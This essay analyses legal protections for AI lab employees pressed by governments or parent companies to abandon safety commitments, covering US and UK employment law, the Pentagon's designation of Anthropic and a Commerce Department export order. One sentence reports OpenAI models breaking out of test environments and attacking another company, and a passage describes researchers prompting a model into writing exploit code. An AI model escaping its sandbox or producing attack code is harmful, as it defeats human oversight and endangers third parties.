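# Protecting AI lab staff whom a government or parent company presses to break safety commitments

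## Who can give AI lab staff orders, and what protection can mean

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish frontier frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and limit them. Ordinary employees carry out these commitments, and they are bound by their contracts, their managers' instructions and the laws of the country they work in. When a defence ministry, an export-control office or a parent company wants a commitment dropped, these employees must comply or refuse. The law gives uneven protection to those who refuse.

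Suppose a safety lead at one of these companies has one test left to run, on whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company promised in its framework to run that test before any release. The test needs nine more days, but on Tuesday her manager tells her to approve the release by Friday.

OpenAI staff have described something similar. In 2024 members of its safety team told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's testing into one week to meet a launch date, according to Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger*. OpenAI denied cutting corners, and one team member said there had been enough time. More recently, two employees warned top executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models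 on time, according to New York Times reporting in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked another company. Staff objections do sometimes succeed, however. OpenAI has since withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns that its researchers raised.

### Where the promise comes from

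Much depends on whether the safety rules the lead is responsible for carrying out come from company policy, a contract or a statute.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4. The company calls the policy a living document and expects to change it again. Revising it this way is sensible in a field that moves so fast, but it also means that the employer who orders a lead to skip a test may also write the rule that requires it.

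A contract is harder to undo, because the other side has to agree. But it matters who the other side is. If the company has promised a customer that it will finish the test, the customer can enforce the promise and the safety lead generally cannot. A term in her own employment contract would be hers to use. Staff in the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, want something of this kind. The organisers of a coming union vote among 1,200 employees hope for a collective agreement that lets them refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, as Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports. (In Britain the terms of such an agreement normally bind an employer in court only once they have become part of individual contracts.)

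A company cannot change a rule set by statute. GovAI traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to the voluntary frameworks, so some of what began as company policy is now law.

James Turner worked for the brewer Anheuser-Busch in California and complained to managers about, among other things, breaches of company policy on refrigerated delivery trucks and on hiring relatives. Years later he resigned after a poor performance review and sued, arguing that the company had pushed him out for complaining. The Supreme Court of California ruled against him on several grounds in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch, Inc* (1994). One was that a wrongful discharge claim, which he had brought, is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies". By the same reasoning, such a claim could not enforce a promise to test for bioweapons risk that rests on company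 policy alone.

Four years later the same court upheld the claim of a quality-control inspector whose employer had fired him after he complained about shipments of defective aircraft parts. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide to California employment law, notes that the public policy in that case came from a regulation, not a statute. The court accepted the government's regulation of aircraft parts as a sufficient basis for the claim.

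### The duty to obey and the power to dismiss

Employees have a legal duty to do as their employer tells them, within limits. *Section 2856* of the California Labor Code (2025) requires them to comply substantially with all directions about their work, except where obedience is impossible or unlawful or would impose "new and unreasonable burdens" on them. Signing a form on Friday is possible and not burdensome, so whether the lead must sign depends on whether signing is unlawful. English courts read a similar duty into every employment contract, requiring the employee to follow lawful and reasonable instructions. An employee there has slightly more room to contest an order, because it must be reasonable as well as lawful.

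Employers in the United States also benefit from at-will employment, which usually lets them dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. California's version, which ALFA International's *California* (2024) quotes, lets either party end a job of no fixed length "at the will of either party on notice to the other". State courts have made exceptions, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2001) describes three main ones. The most common bars dismissals that violate a state's public policy. Another applies where the employer has created an implied contract, for example through spoken assurances or a staff handbook. The third, which a few states recognize, is an implied duty of good faith in the employment relationship.

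The implied-contract exception could matter at AI companies because some have put promises to their staff in writing. Anthropic has a policy that prohibits retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm done to a worker because of a disclosure or refusal) against people who report suspected breaches of its framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, points out that the policy covers only those breaches and does not claim to be a complete whistleblowing policy. A dismissed employee could argue that the policy had become part of her contract, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

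For how bare at-will employment treats a safety objection, the old case to know is one that the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974). George Geary had sold steel tubing to the oil and gas industry for fourteen years. He believed that the company had not adequately tested a new casing for use under high pressure and that it endangered anyone who used it. His superiors ordered him to "follow directions". He agreed to, but kept objecting and took the matter to a vice-president, and the company re-evaluated the product and withdrew it. Then it fired him without notice. (The company disputed that he had caused the withdrawal, but the court had to take his account as true at that stage.)

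Geary lost by four votes to three. The majority thought the natural reading was that he had "made a nuisance of himself" and that the company wanted to keep order among its staff. He argued that continued sales might have exposed the company to criminal and civil liability, but the court called this speculation, particularly since he had succeeded in getting the product taken off the market. The court left room for a different result where a dismissal violates a clear mandate of public policy.

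British law, by contrast, requires an employer to have a fair reason for dismissal and to act reasonably in relying on it, and an employment tribunal can review both. Disobeying a lawful and reasonable instruction can be a fair reason, so the safety lead could still lose, but she would at least get a hearing on whether the instruction was reasonable and whether dismissal was an excessive response to her refusal.

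Two limits on that right will loosen on 1 January 2027. The service an employee generally needs to bring an ordinary unfair-dismissal claim will fall from two years to six months, according to the UK government's guidance, *Unfair dismissal rights*. The cap on compensation, which Brightmine's *Unfair dismissal compensation cap is removed* gives as £123,543 or a year's pay, whichever is lower, will be removed. Whistleblowing claims already have no cap, as Reed Smith's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) notes. The change is large for staff at AI companies, whose pay can exceed the cap. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

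### Refusing, reporting, going public, resigning

The safety lead can refuse to sign, report the problem inside the company or to an authority, tell the public, or leave. People often do more than one of these, and the law treats each differently.

Refusal has the narrowest protection. In the classic American cases, the law protected employees from punishment for refusing to do something illegal. California courts have sided with an employee who refused to join a price-fixing scheme and with one who refused to give false answers to a legislative committee. Reform proposals mostly keep the requirement that the order be illegal. In their guide to what a strong AI whistleblower law should contain, Ganz and Koch recommend protecting people who refuse an order that would require breaking a "law, rule, or regulation". Their recommendation would not cover the lead if no such rule required the test.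 The DeepMind organisers want a broader right that would also cover refusing legal work that an employee finds wrong.

The law protects reporting better. If a report counts as a protected disclosure, the employer may not punish the person who made it. But whistleblower laws often require the report to concern a violation of law, and Ganz and Koch observe that this excludes conduct no law prohibits. Only a few states use a wider test that covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety. Safety staff have a further problem with duty speech, the lawyers' term for statements that are part of the speaker's job. A safety lead who writes "the test is unfinished" is doing her job, so her employer may argue that she was not whistleblowing. Even when the law fully protects the reporter, someone else has to act on her report to stop the release.

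Going public is the riskiest course in the United States. International best practice protects public disclosure when the public danger is urgent or grave, or when nobody addresses the wrongdoing. Ganz and Koch do not recommend such protection to American legislators because they consider it unprecedented in American law. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblower protection.

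Staff can resign without anyone's permission, and departures can have a large effect. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", employees at several companies began organising and some urged executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A month later, the research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over its military contracts, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that such pressure works partly because companies fear losing the talent they need. But this gives staff leverage rather than protection, and only if the company would miss them.

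A person who resigns has usually given up any claim about dismissal. The exception is constructive discharge, where the employer in effect forces the resignation. Under the strict test that the Supreme Court of California set in Turner's case, the employer must have created or knowingly permitted conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would feel compelled to leave. One bad review is not enough. Notes to California's model jury instructions, published by Justia, say a single ultimatum to commit a crime may be enough. An employee given an ultimatum to skip a voluntary test would have a much weaker case.

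### Where the pressure starts

A manager's order may originate with a government that has put pressure on the company. The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic, for example, by telling defence contractors to stop using the company's products, a dispute mentioned in Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Officials who do this need not speak to the company's safety lead. While her employer resists, she has an ally with money and lawyers. If it gives in, she receives an ordinary instruction from her manager and may not learn that a government was behind it.

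A government can also press an employee directly, through a summons, a secrecy order, a criminal charge or a decision about her visa. Her employer cannot lift this pressure, and a law against employer retaliation does not protect her from it. For foreign staff, pressure from the employer and the government can combine, because a worker whose visa depends on her job may lose the right to stay in the country if the company dismisses her.

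The pressure can also come from an owner. Google, which owns DeepMind, agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal. An owner can choose a subsidiary's managers, whom the staff already have a duty to obey, so it has no need to threaten anyone there.

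### When the order is lawful

The main difficulty, as the phrase "any lawful purpose" suggests, is that employment law mostly protects people who resist unlawful orders, and many orders to drop a safety commitment are lawful. For example, a company can usually abandon a voluntary test legally, and a customer can legally ask it to.

Courts have had reasons for drawing the line there. Grace Pierce, a physician, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing a liquid diarrhoea drug for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety was disputed at the time. The team had agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the American market, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula,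 apparently on a directive from the marketing division. She refused, citing the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey recognised for the first time that an employer in that state may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy. But it held that Pierce had not identified such a mandate. She had called the saccharin in the drug controversial, not harmful, and the majority feared chaos in drug research if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. The court also relied on the fact that the Food and Drug Administration had to clear the drug before anyone could test it on people. It wrote that the case would have been "far different" if the agency had refused and Ortho had insisted on testing anyway.

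Justice Pashman, dissenting, accepted the new rule but thought Pierce should have had the chance to satisfy it. He cited the Declaration of Helsinki, the Nuremberg Code and other written standards under which doctors should not take part in experiments they judge unsafe.

The safety lead resembles Pierce more than Geary, whose employer could say that a salesman was no judge of engineering. Unlike Pierce's employer, an AI company generally needs no agency's approval before it releases a model, so her refusal matters more because a court could not count on a regulator to catch the mistake. But the lack of a regulator also leaves her with fewer official rules to cite as public policy, and AI safety has no licensed profession with a code like those Pashman relied on.

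How far a person in such a post could resist a lawful order depends on more than whether the law protects whistleblowers. It depends on the answers to four questions, all of which the rules for United Nations staff address.

1. Is the person free from outside instructions? This requires a rule that forbids governments or owners to direct her work and forbids her to accept their directions. The safety lead has the opposite, a duty to obey managers whom an owner can replace.
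2. Is the person immune from legal process? Immunity would stop courts and prosecutors from pursuing her for what she does in her official role. It matters most when a state acts on the individual. Company employees ordinarily have none.
3. Is the person secure in the post, with an independent tribunal to turn to? At-will employment offers no security, and an American court will usually hear her only if she can name a contract, a statute or a public policy. A British employee has a tribunal, but it acts after the dismissal and usually awards money, by which time the model is out.
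4. Does an institution defend the person? Somebody has to pay for lawyers, object publicly and keep at it for years. A union can do some of this. The employer could do most of it, and has every reason not to when the order was its own.

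## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop two limits on use

In late 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic kept two of them, and in early 2026 the government barred Anthropic's products from defence work. Here the employer took its staff's side and fought the government in court. So far Anthropic has won one case and lost another.

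### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic later supplied Claude Gov, a version for national-security users with looser usage rules than the commercial product. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security objection to these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

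The two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or switch off a model the Pentagon has installed.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. A promise to stay within the law would not have addressed the second concern, because the surveillance might be legal. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

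Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Google later accepted similar wording in its classified contract. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave an interview to The New York Times in February.

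Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

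Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

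### The California ruling

A supply-chain-risk designation bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. Hegseth made two, under different statutes. One statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national-security systems. The other, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear a challenge to a FASCSA designation, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

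Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. On her reading, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or holding out for a contract term.

The California court also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the four-page assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The statute required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters described none. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

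Lin's most important finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove First Amendment retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government took action that would deter an ordinary person from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without that motive.

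It failed to prove that. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without calling them a risk. Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute reached the press, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

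Lin also held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and she rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case ran, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime procurement (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

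The two statutes use different words. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously build unwanted functions into it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies bad intent because it follows references to sabotage and malice. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, instead took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, so the test was what Anthropic does and "not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. That definition covers a company training its model to decline certain tasks.

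Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception, and that the majority had applied it to a company that built its restrictions openly. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

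The statutes' different wording explains why Anthropic could win under one and lose under the other, and Katsas did not say that Lin had misread section 3252. But the wording cannot explain why the two courts disagreed about speech, since they looked at the same events. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered adverse action. It found no link between the two because it thought the Pentagon had acted on the company's refusal of a contract term, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Lin's reading seems to account better for Hegseth's and Trump's posts, which focus on the company's attitude and politics. The majority's view of the Pentagon's practical interest is stronger, since the Pentagon wanted the term in every AI contract and would have objected to a silent refusal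 too.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit treated the lack of advance notice as harmless, and that it accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency partly because the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

### The government's case

The government's argument is easier to take seriously without the social media posts. A military that builds Claude into its systems needs to know that Claude will work when needed. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, and the company that trains it decides what the model will refuse to do. Michael warned in his memo that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

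The government pointed to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Later an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael also said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon phoned for permission in real time. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

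Katsas accepted the core of this argument. He reasoned that because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Hegseth went further and accused "unelected tech executives" of trying to seize a veto over the armed forces, an objection that applies equally to a lone employee who refuses.

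The evidence for the fear about Anthropic is thin. The CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. Michael at first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a mission. A week later, in a second declaration to the California court, he wrote only about the risk in future updates, and the government has since dropped the shut-off claim. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it. The remaining risk is that a supplier could train a model to behave in ways its customer dislikes, which also applies to Anthropic's competitors.

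### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending then. Full-court rehearings are rare, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this petition has better odds than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

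For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider ban, but the FASCSA designation stands. That designation is narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. According to Mondaq, once a contracting officer applies the order to a contract, the contractor must not use Anthropic's products in its Pentagon work but may still use Claude in unrelated business. Steptoe reports that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order that broad enforcement requires.

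### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. The Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it ahead of other work, if he finds the company able to do so. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities.

The Act could therefore give the Pentagon priority over other customers for Claude. It is much less certain that the Act could force Anthropic to drop the two limits, and no court has ruled on that question.

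If the government ordered Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov under a contract without the two clauses, Anthropic could argue that the limits are among its regular terms. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The government would probably reply that terms of sale means things like price and delivery, and that a seller cannot use them to choose the military's missions. The Act also forbids suppliers to impose different terms on defence orders than on comparable ones, which helps Anthropic if it holds other customers to the same limits.

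An order to remove safeguards from the model itself would demand more, because Anthropic cannot patch a finished Claude model like ordinary software and would have to train a replacement. The regulations also allow a supplier to reject an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude without safeguards arguably fits that description. But the administration could rewrite the regulations, and the statute is broader. Its test is whether the company is capable of doing the work, and Anthropic plainly is. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment bars the government from dictating how it trains a model to respond, though courts have barely begun to consider such claims.

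Wilful refusal is a crime under section 4513 of title 50, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but the Act also applies to individuals, so executives could go to prison. Because an order would normally name the company, the executives who decided to defy it would be most at risk, and prosecutors would have a harder case against an engineer who had merely declined a task. The government could also ask a court for an injunction, and disobeying it could bring much larger fines for contempt.

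The power to compel contracts does not cover employment contracts. The president could use it to order Anthropic to deliver a model, but not to make a particular engineer build it or to stop her from resigning.

The power to compel and the criminal penalty are temporary. In 2018 Congress extended them to 30 September 2025, and a short extension appears to have carried them to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has extended them again, they have lapsed, and the government could not carry out a threat to use them until Congress revived them.

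### The compliance shield

Section 4557 of the same title does not expire. It provides that "no person shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Such a rule could be called a compliance shield, because it protects people from liability for harm they do while obeying the government.

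Companies have mostly needed the Defense Production Act's liability shield when defence work delayed other customers' orders. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over airliners delayed during the Vietnam War, and in 1976 a federal appeals court let the manufacturer rely on the shield even though officials had often pressed for priority informally. An AI company that gave in to pressure without a formal order might therefore claim protection too, but it would still have to show that the pressure was connected to the Act.

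In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Act's liability shield gives companies immunity but no right to repayment. Chemical companies had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under orders backed by the Act, and they later settled with veterans for $180 million. Two of the companies asked the government to cover their costs, and the Court ruled against them.

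If the government validly ordered an AI company to release a model before its bioweapons test was finished, the shield could defeat a lawsuit by people later harmed with the model's help. It might also stop a state from fining the company for breaking its published frontier framework. Without those two threats, the company would have less reason to resist, and the safety lead who wanted to finish the test would lose two of her best arguments to management.

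Congress gave telephone companies similar protection in 2008. After the attacks of September 2001, some had helped the National Security Agency with surveillance without court orders, and customers had sued them. The new law required courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that one of several grounds applied, such as that the company had acted on a written request describing the programme as lawful and authorised by the president. Judges could review the certification, but only to check that substantial evidence supported it. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2011.

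That immunity came after companies had cooperated, whereas the Defense Production Act's protection is in place before anyone obeys. Both cover employees as well as companies, but neither provides any reward for refusing. Qwest, a telephone company that reportedly turned the agency down, gained nothing from the 2008 law. Neither did Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who had exposed the company's cooperation. The immunity ended the main lawsuit that relied on his documents.

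### What this leaves for an engineer

Anthropic's employees cannot rely on the company's constitutional claims. The First Amendment restrains the government and does not stop a private employer from dismissing someone for what she says or refuses to do. If Amodei had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, an engineer who refused to help carry them out could not have used the company's claim against the government, and she would have had no First Amendment claim against the company. As an at-will employee, she would have had to show that the order was illegal to contest a dismissal.

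An engineer would have a claim of her own if officials punished her directly for speaking, but a quiet refusal is harder to protect. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing someone for avoiding complicity is not automatically punishing speech, though it found signs that the administration objected to what Anthropic said. The D.C. Circuit drew much the same distinction against the company. Under that distinction, an engineer who declines a task and says nothing in public is not protected as a speaker.

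The shield does not help her either, since it covers acts of compliance. If she sued over her dismissal, her employer might even invoke the shield, arguing that it had to replace her to fulfil the order. That argument would stretch the words "directly or indirectly" a long way, but they are broad enough for a lawyer to try it.

The two limits were contract terms, so Anthropic could have dropped them by signing a new agreement, without asking any engineer to change the model. Many staff would therefore never have been asked to do anything they could refuse. The designations applied to the company's products and contracts and left its employees free to work, unlike the export-control order of June 2026, which shut out foreign staff.

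### What staff at rival companies did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". Hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided* (2026), urging their own leaders to hold to the same two limits.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March and filed again on 22 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Lin cited their brief as evidence that the punishment would deter others from speaking, one of the things Anthropic had to prove.

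The OpenAI and Google employees signed in their personal capacities. This made clear to the court that they were not speaking for their companies, but it did not protect them if their companies objected.

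## The export-control order that shut out foreign staff

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the US Commerce Department forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Unlike the Pentagon's designations, this order shut many of Anthropic's own employees out of its newest models.

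### Eighteen days in June

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to send the models abroad or release them to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the quoted phrase from Bloomberg's copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain the danger.

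Anthropic executives had less than 90 minutes to remove the models, according to New York Times reporting in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. The letter did not demand a shutdown for Americans, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Managers' explanations to staff changed several times, and one employee wrote, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Some employees heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, while others heard that someone had found a serious security flaw.

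Researchers at Amazon had found a flaw in Fable 5, though its seriousness is disputed. They had prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused. Anthropic called the finding narrow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes later tests by the company that support this. All eight other models it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

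On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, whose safeguards the government wanted repaired. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

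### How a letter can bind one company

The Export Administration Regulations govern which civilian products and technologies with military uses may leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule, but it can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

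Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a BIS regulation, allows the agency to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how that regulation covers a British engineer in San Francisco, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use.

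In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

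The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign persons, so in an AI company's office the rule mostly affects staff on temporary visas.

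### Does using a model release its technology?

A deemed export requires a "release", and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend BIS's power to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

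The government could reply that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, so access amounts to release. It could also reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to build a controlled cyber weapon. Harvard Law Review answers the first argument by comparing such copying to working backwards from a finished program to its source code. Engineers can do this with difficulty, yet the regulations say that giving a foreigner the finished program is not a deemed export. The second argument is better, but it would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

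The legal basis for applying the order to ordinary customers was therefore weak. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court to strike the order down. The government has a much stronger case for applying it to Anthropic's own staff, because some of them handle the weights directly, and giving someone the weights probably releases the technology. If Congress or a court limited such orders to weights, customers would regain access, but many foreign engineers would still be shut out.

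### Penalties

Export law punishes individuals as well as companies. Under the 2018 Act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term for defying an order under the Defense Production Act is one year. Aiding an export violation is also a crime, so an American engineer who knowingly lent her login to a barred colleague would risk prosecution, as would the colleague.

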